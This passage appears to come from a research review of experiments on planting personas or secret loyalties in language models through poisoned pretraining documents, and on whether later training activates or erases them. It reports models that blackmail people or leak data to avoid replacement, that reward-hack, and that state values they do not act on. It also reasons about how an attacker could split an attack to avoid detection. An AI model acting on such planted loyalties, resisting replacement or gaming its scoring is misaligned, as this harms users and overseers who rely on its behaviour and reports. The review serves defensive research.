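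Implanting one belief can also shift others. According to the forum post *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model adjusted related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model kept its control beliefs steadier but did not always adjust the related ones. If larger models generally contain such changes, a planted persona would cause fewer suspicious side effects, but its traits might also spread less reliably to new situations.

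In Churina and colleagues' experiment, scores on a test of common-sense reasoning fell sharply, and with prolonged training the models' explanations of their false answers broke down into repetition. But Wang and colleagues found almost no loss of general ability in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3. The results may differ because Churina and colleagues trained much smaller models repeatedly on a handful of facts. Benchmark tests like the Olmo team's could therefore fail to detect a well-made set of documents.

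### Claims in a prompt and claims in the weights

A prompt normally produces a shallower belief than synthetic document fine-tuning, but training can narrow the gap. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by a statement of its false fact. When they then put new false facts in the prompt, the belief rate on simple questions rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

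Models with a single fact trained in by SDF still held on to it better when a user pushed back than models given the fact in a prompt. In a 27-billion-parameter model, most of the apparent belief from prompting was closer to obedience, because the model's answers followed the new fact but usually cited the prompt as the source. An attacker usually can't control a developer's prompts, so the more durable beliefs in the weights are what matter for poisoning.

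Sutradhar and Roger also decoded the models' internal activations and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". When a model trained on one false fact discussed that fact, few of these words appeared, but they did appear for other false facts, so the change was at least partly specific to the implanted fact. However, models trained this way also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a nonexistent river. If this also happens when the documents are a tiny part of a large corpus, a defender might be able to use it as a warning sign without knowing what an attacker had planted.

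### From facts to a character

Some of the implanted stories contained invented people. One false claim that Slocum and colleagues implanted was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, and the background story credited this discovery to a fictional researcher, Elena Marconi. When a user who had not mentioned Marconi asked the trained model to improve a trading algorithm, the model cited her 2018 research as part of the basis for its design. A model can therefore learn about a fictional person from documents and use that knowledge in practical work.

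But none of these experiments tested whether a model would start to behave like such a person. An attacker also may not need the depth of belief that the tests measure, since a model can play Sherlock Holmes perfectly well without believing that he is real.

The evidence is weakest for claims about the model itself. Sutradhar and Roger decline to claim that their models believed facts about their own situation, because behaviour alone cannot show whether a model believes such a fact or is going along with it. Slocum and colleagues note that they implanted isolated facts rather than values or large systems of belief. Both limitations matter for secret loyalties, which involve values and have to be the assistant's own.

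There are signs that descriptions of the assistant can affect its behaviour. In the preliminary study *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how its work is scored, without showing it doing so. This training could make the behaviour more or less common. Other researchers have come closer to telling a model how to act, using documents that state a backdoor rule in prose or set out an assistant's values.

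Slocum and colleagues also trained in a different order. They added the documents to finished chat models, whereas a persona planted in pretraining would have to last through all of post-training. Wang and colleagues did fine-tune some of their models on worked maths problems afterwards, and the false beliefs did not weaken. But this result may not carry over to a persona, because maths problems are unrelated to false beliefs about cakes, while post-training directly shapes how the assistant behaves.

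## Experiments in which earlier documents decide what later fine-tuning teaches

Researchers can test the two-stage hypothesis without building anything harmful. If early documents shape what a model learns from later examples, two models trained on different documents and then fine-tuned on the same examples should end up with different values. Alignment researchers have run this experiment because they want models to learn good behaviour for the right reasons.

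### Identical fine-tuning, different values

Some developers write a long document, called a model spec or constitution, that describes how their model should behave. They usually teach this behavior through example conversations, which leave room for interpretation. If the assistant in these conversations prefers cream cheese to Brie, it may be because cream cheese is cheaper or seems more American, or for no further reason. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

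One experiment used two specs that explained the same cheese preferences, one by affordability and the other by pro-American values. Separate copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model were trained on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned on exactly the same chats about cheese. The affordability model then preferred cheaper, more accessible things in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the pro-American model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The result held on average over four training runs with different random seeds.

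A reviewer who saw only the cheese chats could not have predicted which of these values the model would acquire. This is the best evidence so far for Kwon's suggestion that harmless later data can activate something planted earlier. However, anyone who read the earlier documents would have found the link between cheese and patriotism stated explicitly.

Li and colleagues also trained models on the documents without the cheese chats, fine-tuning them on general instruction data instead. These models generalized the intended value to new areas less well than the models trained on both the documents and the cheese chats. The cheese chats therefore strengthened a value they never mentioned, as the persona selection model would predict.

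Ordinary pretraining already covers thrift and patriotism, however, so the documents only had to connect those ideas to cheese. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used an invented world to limit how much ordinary pretraining could help the model. The model plays a dispatcher who assigns trading crews to shipping runs. One set of documents described dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew, and another described dispatchers who follow a charter with rules about which crews are qualified and whose turn it is.

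After the document training, every model received general instruction training on 100 million tokens of data from the Olmo 3 project, then trained on 8,192 examples in which both policies lead to the same choice. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the policies lead to different choices. For GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, the version trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the version trained on the profit documents picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

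The documents still determined the model's choices after a round of unrelated fine-tuning, as an attacker would need them to. But replacing 2% of the examples with ones that favoured the opposite policy was enough to reverse the model's preference. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the documents had no effect on behaviour at any amount the researchers tried, up to 50 million tokens.

### Less fine-tuning data for the same result

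Li and colleagues also tested the method on a more serious problem, agentic misalignment. In these tests, a model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data. The fine-tuning examples were very different from this test, as each was a short conversation with one question and one answer. The documents discussed a spec that explains, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement. The table gives the share of tests in which the model took a harmful action.

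| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written-out reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents alone did much worse than the combination. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer examples with the documents than without them to reach a similar result. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer when the examples contained only answers, and about 10 times fewer when they also contained reasoning. These figures are rough because they come from one training run per condition.

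Kwon's claim that early documents lower the amount of later data needed depends on a reduction of this kind. To illustrate, 80,000 examples would be 3.5% of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set. A 40-fold reduction would leave 2,000 examples, or less than 0.1%.

The 40-fold reduction in examples is also much larger than in the earlier illustration with odds, where a thousandfold head start only halved the number needed. For a head start to explain this reduction, the documents would have had to produce nearly all of the shift toward the persona, and the model should already have behaved well before any fine-tuning on the spec, which it didn't. A better explanation may be that the documents changed what the model took each example as evidence for. Alternatively, large sets of examples are repetitive, so removing most of them might make little difference.

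The agentic tests measured how many examples the model needed, but not how much each one revealed to a reader. The examples openly showed the behaviour the researchers wanted, since nobody had a reason to disguise it. An attacker would want to use few examples that each reveal little, and the tests don't show that both are possible at once. The cheese and shipping experiments used less revealing examples, but they did not measure whether the model needed fewer of them.

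The advantage also shrank with more fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B showed almost no misalignment with or without the documents. Heavy post-training may make early documents less important, but Li and colleagues point out that the test had become too easy to show whether it does.

The result also depends on what the documents explain. The researchers compared three specs built around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and a third added detailed subrules of about the same total length as the reasons. Reasons and subrules both reduced misalignment, but they differed in how well they kept the model from reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. If the same holds for a hostile persona,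 the most effective documents might read like thoughtful essays on why an AI system acts as it does. A filter for descriptions of bad behaviour could easily miss them.

### Whether post-training picks up the persona

Li and colleagues inserted their documents shortly before fine-tuning, whereas an outsider's web pages could enter at any point in pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* covers earlier insertion. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens from the corpus behind Olmo 3. They added comments averaging 53 tokens, written in the voice of the future assistant, to about 10% of the documents. Each comment responds to the preceding text and cites relevant articles from a 35-article constitution. A special marker precedes every comment and later opens the assistant's turn in a chat.

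The comments made up about 0.55% of the training text. For comparison, the researchers trained one model without comments and another with them only in a final stage of pretraining. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the answers expressed the persona and cited the constitution.

Before fine-tuning, the comments had made little measurable difference on two tests. One was a four-choice test of whether a model picks the action that the constitution supports. The other was a set of moral dilemmas about AI systems, and the training never targeted these dilemmas.

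| | With comments | Without comments |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution test, before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 49.3% |
| Constitution test, after fine-tuning | 66.7% | 55.2% |

On the dilemmas, the model with comments made misaligned choices less often, by 2.8 percentage points before fine-tuning and 18.2 points afterwards. The first gap is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers phrased the questions differently before and after fine-tuning, so only these gaps can be compared between the two stages.

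A developer who ran such tests on the pretrained model would have missed most of the comments' effect. This is a benign example of the problem Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues worry about, in which checks on one stage find nothing wrong. But the tests were not designed to find a planted persona. A developer who let the pretrained model continue a text after the special marker would probably have seen it cite an unfamiliar constitution.

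To find out what persona binding depends on, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with the same prompts but ordinary answers from the source datasets. The benefit on the dilemmas appeared only with answers that matched the persona. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, also succeeded less often with those answers. In a model that had seen the comments throughout pretraining and again at the end, jailbreaks succeeded on 39% of prompts after fine-tuning on ordinary answers and 12% after fine-tuning on matching ones.

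Under ordinary post-training, the persona stayed largely dormant. This would help an attacker avoid early discovery, but planting documents alone is unlikely to be enough, and someone also has to supply later examples that fit the persona. In this study, every answer in the matched set fit the persona, and the researchers compared that set only with one in which no answers did. They did not test whether a few thousand matching answers mixed with ordinary ones would be enough.

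In a second test, the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked questions that would normally prompt the model to cite it. The model still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five articles. The model trained without comments never did, because its training data never mentioned the article. A trait can therefore pass from pretraining into the assistant's behaviour without appearing in the fine-tuning data.

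However, four-fifths of the effect disappeared, and citing a value is easier than acting on it. The model also had a strong cue, because the remaining examples taught it to cite neighbouring articles of the same constitution.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues changed their view of how the chat format affects binding as the project grew. In their early results, successful jailbreaks fell by about 60%, but a mismatched marker eliminated this safety benefit. In the full paper, which used larger models and more tests, they found that matching the marker has only a small effect and that matching the content of the answers matters most.

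In a related test, the researchers replaced the usual chat format with a plain question-and-answer layout only after training was complete. Resistance to jailbreaks collapsed in all the models, but their choices on the constitution test and the dilemmas barely changed. Being unable to predict a developer's chat format may therefore hinder an attacker less than the early results suggested, at least if the attacker aims to change values.

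Two further comparisons in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* are harder to reconcile with the work of Li and colleagues. Adding the comments only at the end of pretraining made the model more resistant to jailbreaks but did not improve its choices on the dilemmas, whereas documents inserted at about that point had a large effect on the Llama and Qwen models. In a smaller run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with third-person comments scored close to one trained without comments on the constitution test. Like those comments, an attacker's documents would mostly describe a character from the outside.

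The studies used different kinds of text, different tests and models of very different sizes, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Model size is a good candidate because the benefit of early comments on the dilemmas was 2.2 points in the smaller run and 18.2 in the larger one, although the larger run also used five times as much text.

### How far an activated persona spreads

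An attacker gains little from activating a persona that appears only in the topics covered by the later examples. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how personas spread after fine-tuning without earlier documents. They trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers that either gave unsafe advice or flattered the user, all within one subject, such as medicine. They then compared how often the persona appeared in that subject and in others, such as home repairs.

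The two rates approximately followed a straight line after a standard transformation:

Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained).

Here p_trained is the rate in the subject used for training, p_new is the rate in another subject, and Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The slope β is how much the persona grows in the new subject as it grows in the training subject. With made-up values of α = −1 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe advice on home repairs 31% of the time. If the first rate rose to 98%, the second would be about 50%.

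For each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison, one line fitted all five models well. When the researchers predicted each model's behaviour from a line fitted to the other four, the predictions typically explained 94% of the variation for flattery but only 67% for unsafe advice. For the spread of unsafe advice from extreme sports to medicine, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models.

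Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line relating a trait's strength in the training topics to its strength elsewhere. An attacker who keeps a trait faint in the training topics to avoid notice should therefore expect it to be faint elsewhere too. Updating only the last three layers of the network flattened the line for unsafe advice. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when only the first three layers were updated. A developer could use this to contain unwanted traits, but it made no difference to flattery, which appeared in new subjects almost as often as in the old one.

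These lines come from models that were not trained on documents about the persona. Mukherjee and colleagues note that in earlier research on classification tasks, different pretraining could change the line. The cheese experiment looks like an example, because the same cheese chats led to different behaviour elsewhere depending on which documents came before them. If poisoned documents can do the same, a developer who uses clean models to estimate how far a trait spreads could seriously underestimate it.

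An attacker also needs the later fine-tuning to bring out traits of the persona that its examples leave out. Baines and colleagues tested this with their shipping charter. They fine-tuned models on examples that openly followed the charter but required only five of its seven rules, and then tested the other two. Training on the charter documents first raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53%, and that of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 26% to 37%. Both models fully learned the five rules in the examples, with or without the documents.

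The gains on the missing rules shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of those rules in the documents with plain descriptions. This matters for secret loyalties because the loyalty is the one trait an attacker would leave out of the later examples, and in these experiments the missing traits came through only part of the time. To make the loyalty come through more reliably, the documents would have to show the character acting on it, which is also what a reviewer would find easiest to recognise.

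A team at Google DeepMind saw a similar problem when it adapted the method to a commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash. The documents described a world in which Gemini has certain good traits. Early versions of the model could list these traits when asked about important values, but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Later versions did better, and training on the documents often added to the benefits of fine-tuning on chats, though not on every test.

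### Control over both stages

In all the two-stage experiments, the same people wrote the documents and fine-tuning examples to fit together and ran the training. They could also inspect the result and try again. The Google DeepMind team spent many weeks without positive results, and its documents often severely damaged the model's general abilities. The team had the most success after it generated documents from a carefully structured plan, rewrote them and removed repeated patterns. An outsider who publishes web pages could not refine the text in this way.

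A loss of ability could also alert the developer. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) links such a loss in Model Spec Midtraining to training on outputs that the model had not produced itself. The paper's remedy is to mix in harmless outputs from the model being trained, which an outside attacker cannot do.

The amounts of text were large, though perhaps not impossibly so.

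| Experiment | Persona or policy text | Share of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's pretraining text | Fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, agentic tests | 41 million tokens | 0.0007% | 1,250 to 80,000 |
| Baines and colleagues, main shipping test | 190 million tokens | 0.003% | 8,192 |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, larger models | 2.7 billion tokens | 0.05% | 300,000 |

All three amounts are below the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues allow their attacker in most experiments, but even the smallest would take roughly 80,000 documents of the length that Slocum and colleagues used. None of these studies tried to find the minimum amount needed. The shares in the table understate how concentrated the text was. In the shipping experiments, half of the midtraining text was about the chosen policy, and the model was trained on all of it shortly before fine-tuning.

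The examples relevant to the persona also came as a separate set or made up all of the fine-tuning data, whereas an attacker could probably add only a small share to a developer's own data. Small shares can still have visible effects if they form a pattern. The Google DeepMind team once included examples in which the model asks for clarification of vague questions. Each was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification even when asked what 1 + 1 is. The team then built a tool that uses a language model to look for patterns across batches of examples. Such a tool is a more promising defence against a split attack than reading examples one at a time.

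Also, these models could express their installed values openly, so none had to hide a loyalty or behave normally until a principal's interests were at stake. Researchers have trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and Anthropic reproduced this with three stages of training, but they too controlled every stage.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* mixed 60,000 extra documents into its pretraining data for experiments on poisoning and false beliefs. Some contained backdoor triggers, and others were about fictional science. The researchers did not run these experiments, but the documents remain in the data they released.

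## Experiments in which later training weakens what documents installed

A planted persona has to survive all the training after the poisoned documents, and most of that training is unrelated to the persona. Several research groups have tested how well the effects of documents last. Their results conflict, and the later training they used differed a lot.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

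In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI systems makes it behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, roughly 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, such as designing their own successors. The AI in one model's documents chose the misaligned action, meaning one that serves its own ends against its developers' wishes, while the AI in the other model's documents chose the aligned action. They trained a third model on text with most discussion of AI removed.

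Each of the test's 4,174 questions offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the questions. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Training text | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
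| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AIs had a much larger effect than the others, and that effect carried over to new situations. The documents about misaligned AIs made only a small difference, and none in situations they did not cover.

All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When a system prompt asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without synthetic documents. The model trained on documents about misaligned AIs also ended up better behaved than the model trained without synthetic documents, so the harm from those documents did not last. Tice and colleagues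 suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. An attacker who plants an openly malicious character could therefore make the model slightly safer.

When the researchers added documents about misaligned AIs only late in training, the increase in misaligned choices did survive post-training. The documents totaled about 500 million tokens, or 0.09% of all the text. That is just within Zhang and colleagues' usual budget for an attacker, but an outsider could not choose when in training the documents appear.

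OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, applied the same documents to a more realistic model. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's small reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about aligned AIs, another on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither set. They then gave all three copies fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

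On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the original study. The gaps mostly vanished on seven chat tests that were more realistic and covered topics such as deception in conversations drawn from ChatGPT traffic. The two document-trained models scored about the same on five of these tests. On one of the other two, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs behaved better. Both document-trained models usually matched or beat the model with no extra documents, perhaps because any discussion of alignment makes the subject more prominent to a model.

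The three average scores did not differ significantly in tests of the models as agents, which included coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. Across the realistic tests, further reinforcement learning changed behaviour more than the choice of documents did.

This is evidence against an attack that relies on stories about disloyal AIs to make a commercial model disloyal. It is weaker evidence against a split attack, because nothing in the later training was meant to activate what the documents described. The final scores also cannot show whether reasoning training erased a broad effect or the documents never had one.

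### Conflicting examples

The shipping experiments of Baines and colleagues did include activation, and they show that other data can easily undo it. When the model assigns crews to runs, it is given each crew's skills, recent work and prices. The charter rules out crews that lack the skill or specialty for a run or have already done three runs that week. It then ranks the rest by criteria such as who has had the least work that year, but never by price. On average, the crew selected under the charter cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest crew.

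As described earlier, models fine-tuned on 8,192 examples that fit both policies mostly kept to the policy in their documents. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 (2%) of the examples replaced by ones that clearly favoured the other policy. The table shows the results for GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model. The remaining answers chose another crew or were unreadable.

| Documents | Fine-tuning examples | Followed the charter | Chose the cheapest crew |
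|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% | 7% |
| Charter | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 13% | 82% |
| Unrelated | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 5% | 92% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 5% | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 38% | 46% |
| Unrelated | 2% favour the charter | 77% | 9% |

The rows for unrelated documents show how much influence the original documents kept. After training on the conflicting examples, the model that had read 190 million tokens about the charter followed it only 8 points more often than one that had never read about the charter. The profit documents kept more influence. They no longer produced a strong preference for the cheapest crew, but the model still followed the charter only half as often as one without those documents. Baines and colleagues saw such resistance to later training in only one case, and most of their results come from a single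 training run.

Increasing the documents about the charter from 190 million to a billion tokens only raised how often the model followed it after the conflicting examples from 13% to 17%. Conflicting examples also weakened the documents' effect when equal numbers favoured each side. In one test, 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured the cheapest crew and the rest were ambiguous, and training on this mix removed most of the documents' influence.

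The earlier illustration with odds helps explain this. An example that both policies predict equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even thousands of them leave the odds where the documents set them. A clear example strongly favours one policy, so 164 of them together shift the odds a lot. The documents decided the outcome only when the later data contained no information about which policy was right.

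The researchers found a similar but slower decline when they reran Li and colleagues' email-agent experiment. After training on the documents and well-behaved examples, Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions in 6% of tests. Replacing 2% of the examples with badly behaved ones raised this rate to 31%, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents. Replacing 20% returned the rate to 67%, the same as before any of this training. Qwen3-32B returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were bad.

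They also repeated the cheese experiment on six models, with two sets of values each. The documents and the cheese chats together clearly produced more than the sum of their separate effects in only six of the twelve cases. The original result therefore holds for some models but is not dependable, and an attacker would not know in advance how a given model would respond.

### Erasure by accident

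A developer could remove a planted persona without knowing it was there. Whether this happens depends on how often the ordinary post-training data shows the assistant doing something the persona would not do. Every refusal of a harmful request conflicts with an openly malicious persona, and Olmo 3's fine-tuning data contains many of them. Ordinary data conflicts with a secretly loyal persona far less often. If the persona is loyal to a large company, the data probably includes some fair comparisons of that company's products with those of its rivals, but if it is loyal to an obscure organisation, the data may contain no conflicting examples.

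It is unclear how many conflicting examples would be enough. In the shipping experiments, the 164 conflicting examples were 2% of a dataset devoted entirely to the relevant choice. The same share of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set would be about 45,000 examples, far more than are likely to concern any one principal. But a few hundred might be enough if what matters is their share of the relevant examples, or simply their number. Baines and colleagues did not test this.

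Later training may weaken what documents installed even when it doesn't conflict with them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a few thousand documents that linked AI systems with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, while a model trained on compassionate question-and-answer pairs scored 40%. Both models were then trained on ordinary instruction data unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the document-trained model scored 48% and the other 42%. After 5,000, both scored 52%. The experiment was small, and the document-trained model was trained on far more text about compassion than the other.

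Fine-tuning can also erase traits that an attacker leaves out of the fine-tuning examples. Baines and colleagues wrote documents about an invented programming language, Python 4, with unusual rules, such as ending lines in two semicolons and putting underscores between groups of digits in large numbers. They then fine-tuned models on solutions that used four of the rules and avoided four others. The table shows how often models followed the four omitted rules in tests designed to require them.

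| Model | Text about Python 4 | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 22 million tokens | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 56 million tokens | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion parameters | 200 million tokens | 75% | 68% | 50% |

During the same training, the models got better at the four rules in the examples. They may have learned that Python 4 code looks like the examples and therefore doesn't use the other rules. This is a serious problem for the idea that harmless examples can activate a whole character. If an attacker fine-tunes a model on a character's politeness and caution but never its loyalty, the model might learn a polite, cautious character with no loyalty, and more activation data would then make the attack less effective.

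The larger models kept more of the omitted rules, but they had also trained on more text about them. When all three models trained on the same 40 million tokens, the largest no longer had an advantage. The result is also specific to a setting where the later examples imitate a distinctive code style. In the shipping experiments, documents did raise compliance with rules that the fine-tuning left out.

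### Reinforcement learning

In the shipping task, reinforcement learning weakened the planted motive, although it might be expected to preserve it because the model learns from its own answers. Baines and colleagues needed a model that could reason, so they trained a 26-billion-parameter base model on the charter documents and added the resulting weight changes to the public chat version. After fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, this model followed the charter at least 20 percentage points more often than a control. When they instead used reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task, without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 points and both models usually chose the cheapest crew.

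Both policies earned the same reward, so the reward could not have favoured profit directly. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened whichever method was already easiest for the model, and comparing prices is simpler than working through a charter. If so, a planted loyalty would be at a disadvantage whenever serving the principal required extra reasoning but earned no extra reward.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that the effects of documents can last through later training. They wanted to stop Claude models from blackmailing people in fictional scenarios where the AI faces replacement. Documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about admirable AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the documents were not about blackmail. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to several versions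 of a small Claude model. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that the versions that started out better behaved stayed better behaved than the others throughout.

The reinforcement learning in that experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. A developer's training would not normally reward a secret loyalty. The result shows that reinforcement learning does not always remove what documents have installed, but it is weak evidence that a hostile persona would survive.

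In the same study, Kutasov and colleagues say they think Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail because their safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining when they had to act as agents. When the researchers gave the AI in a sabotage scenario a name other than Claude, it misbehaved much more often. A planted persona might likewise disappear from ordinary chats but survive in kinds of work that post-training does not cover, which would be useful to an attacker.

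Documents can also influence what a model learns from reinforcement learning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens about AI systems that misbehave only in a context identified by an invented word. They then trained it on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mentioned the context. Finally, they trained the model to give dangerous advice while telling it that it was in that context. They aimed to keep the bad behaviour from spreading to other contexts.

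The documents reduced dangerous advice outside the special context but did not eliminate it. The model gave such advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had the same final training without the documents. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of example answers, documents covering several kinds of misbehaviour kept dangerous advice rare outside the context in every run, while each narrower set of documents failed to do so in at least one run.

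This is close to what a split attack requires. The documents' effect survived ordinary fine-tuning and then changed what a later stage did to the model. Before the final training, the model almost never misbehaved, even when the prompt hinted at the special context, so a test at that point would have found little wrong.

But the method did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family, and it gave mixed results on one with 550 billion. Increasing the documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens made it less effective. The behaviour also spread beyond its intended context. After the final training, a prompt that used an ordinary English word for a similar context raised the rate of dangerous advice from 21% to 51%. An attacker's hidden behaviour might spread in the same way, which would give testers a better chance of finding it by accident.

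### Why the results disagree

Tice and colleagues and OpenAI used the same collection of documents, so the choice of documents cannot explain the gap between their results. But OpenAI trained its model on far fewer of them and then applied reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Tice and colleagues did not test. The two studies also agree more than their headline results suggest, since both found an effect on multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, and only OpenAI looked at realistic conversations and agents.

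Distance from the documents does not fully explain these results, because Anthropic's documents improved behaviour in blackmail scenarios they never mentioned. Those documents described a detailed character and the reasons for its behaviour, while OpenAI's described single decisions in fictional scenarios. Anthropic also revised its data repeatedly and chose later training that supported it, which an attacker usually could not do.

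Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their effect faded while Tice and colleagues' lasted because of the order of training. They added documents to a model that was already instruction-tuned, whereas Tice and colleagues trained from scratch. If they are right, an attacker who poisons pretraining has an advantage. However, Brazilek and Tidmarsh also found that ordinary fine-tuning sharply reduced compassion in a model that had not been instruction-tuned, so order explains at most part of the difference. The number of documents may matter more, as Tice and colleagues used several thousand times as many.

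The model's existing beliefs also matter. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 200 million tokens of documents presenting reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable and useful. They then used reinforcement learning on coding problems that rewarded such cheating. They hoped that a model that saw cheating as acceptable would not become malicious in other ways when it learned to cheat. Instead, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents, with average scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

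When the documents instead linked reward hacking to particular ethical views that the model had not previously associated with it, training the model to cheat brought out those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association much more reliably than they can override an old one. This favours the part of the attack that ties an invented character's habits to a loyalty. But a secret loyalty also has to override, at least sometimes, the well-established idea that an assistant works for its user.

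According to Baines and colleagues, *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho et al., 2026) found that documents about a constitution helped in several settings, but helped less when the model had to resist pressure or conflict after fine-tuning. In November 2026, *It's Just a Small Weapon* still described it as unclear whether good character learned in training survives further reinforcement learning, and the same uncertainty applies to bad character.

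### Motives that a model describes but does not follow

Baines and colleagues used ordinary chat tests to compare two models trained on the charter documents. The model fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples followed the charter 90% of the time, while the one whose fine-tuning data included the 2% of conflicting examples followed it 13% of the time. The tests included a quiz on the charter, open questions about how to choose a crew, and questions about whether to follow a rule or save money. Some questions were unrelated to shipping, such as how to choose between two equally qualified nurses.

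The two models differed noticeably only on the assignment task itself. Both knew the charter, recited its criteria when asked how they would choose, and endorsed rules over profit about equally often. In the version trained with reinforcement learning, the model used the charter in its written reasoning to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then picked the cheapest one in the same answer. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

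Jose and Stastny's model also passed its belief tests. It defended reward hacking when challenged and approved of its own cheating answers, but the belief did not determine what it learned next. The tests resembled those of Slocum and colleagues, so strong results on them may not predict how a planted persona will respond to further training. Kutasov and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem in Claude. Models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

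A model's answers can mislead a defender about how it will act. The model may describe a disloyal character in detail but no longer act like one, because later training has changed its behaviour and left the knowledge in place. It may also endorse all the right values in conversation and still act on others when it has a real task to do. A tester who asks about a suspected principal could therefore find traces of planted documents even after the attack has failed. To find out whether it succeeded, the tester would have to give the model work in which the principal's interests conflict with the user's.

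## Experiments that poison pretraining and then train on clean data

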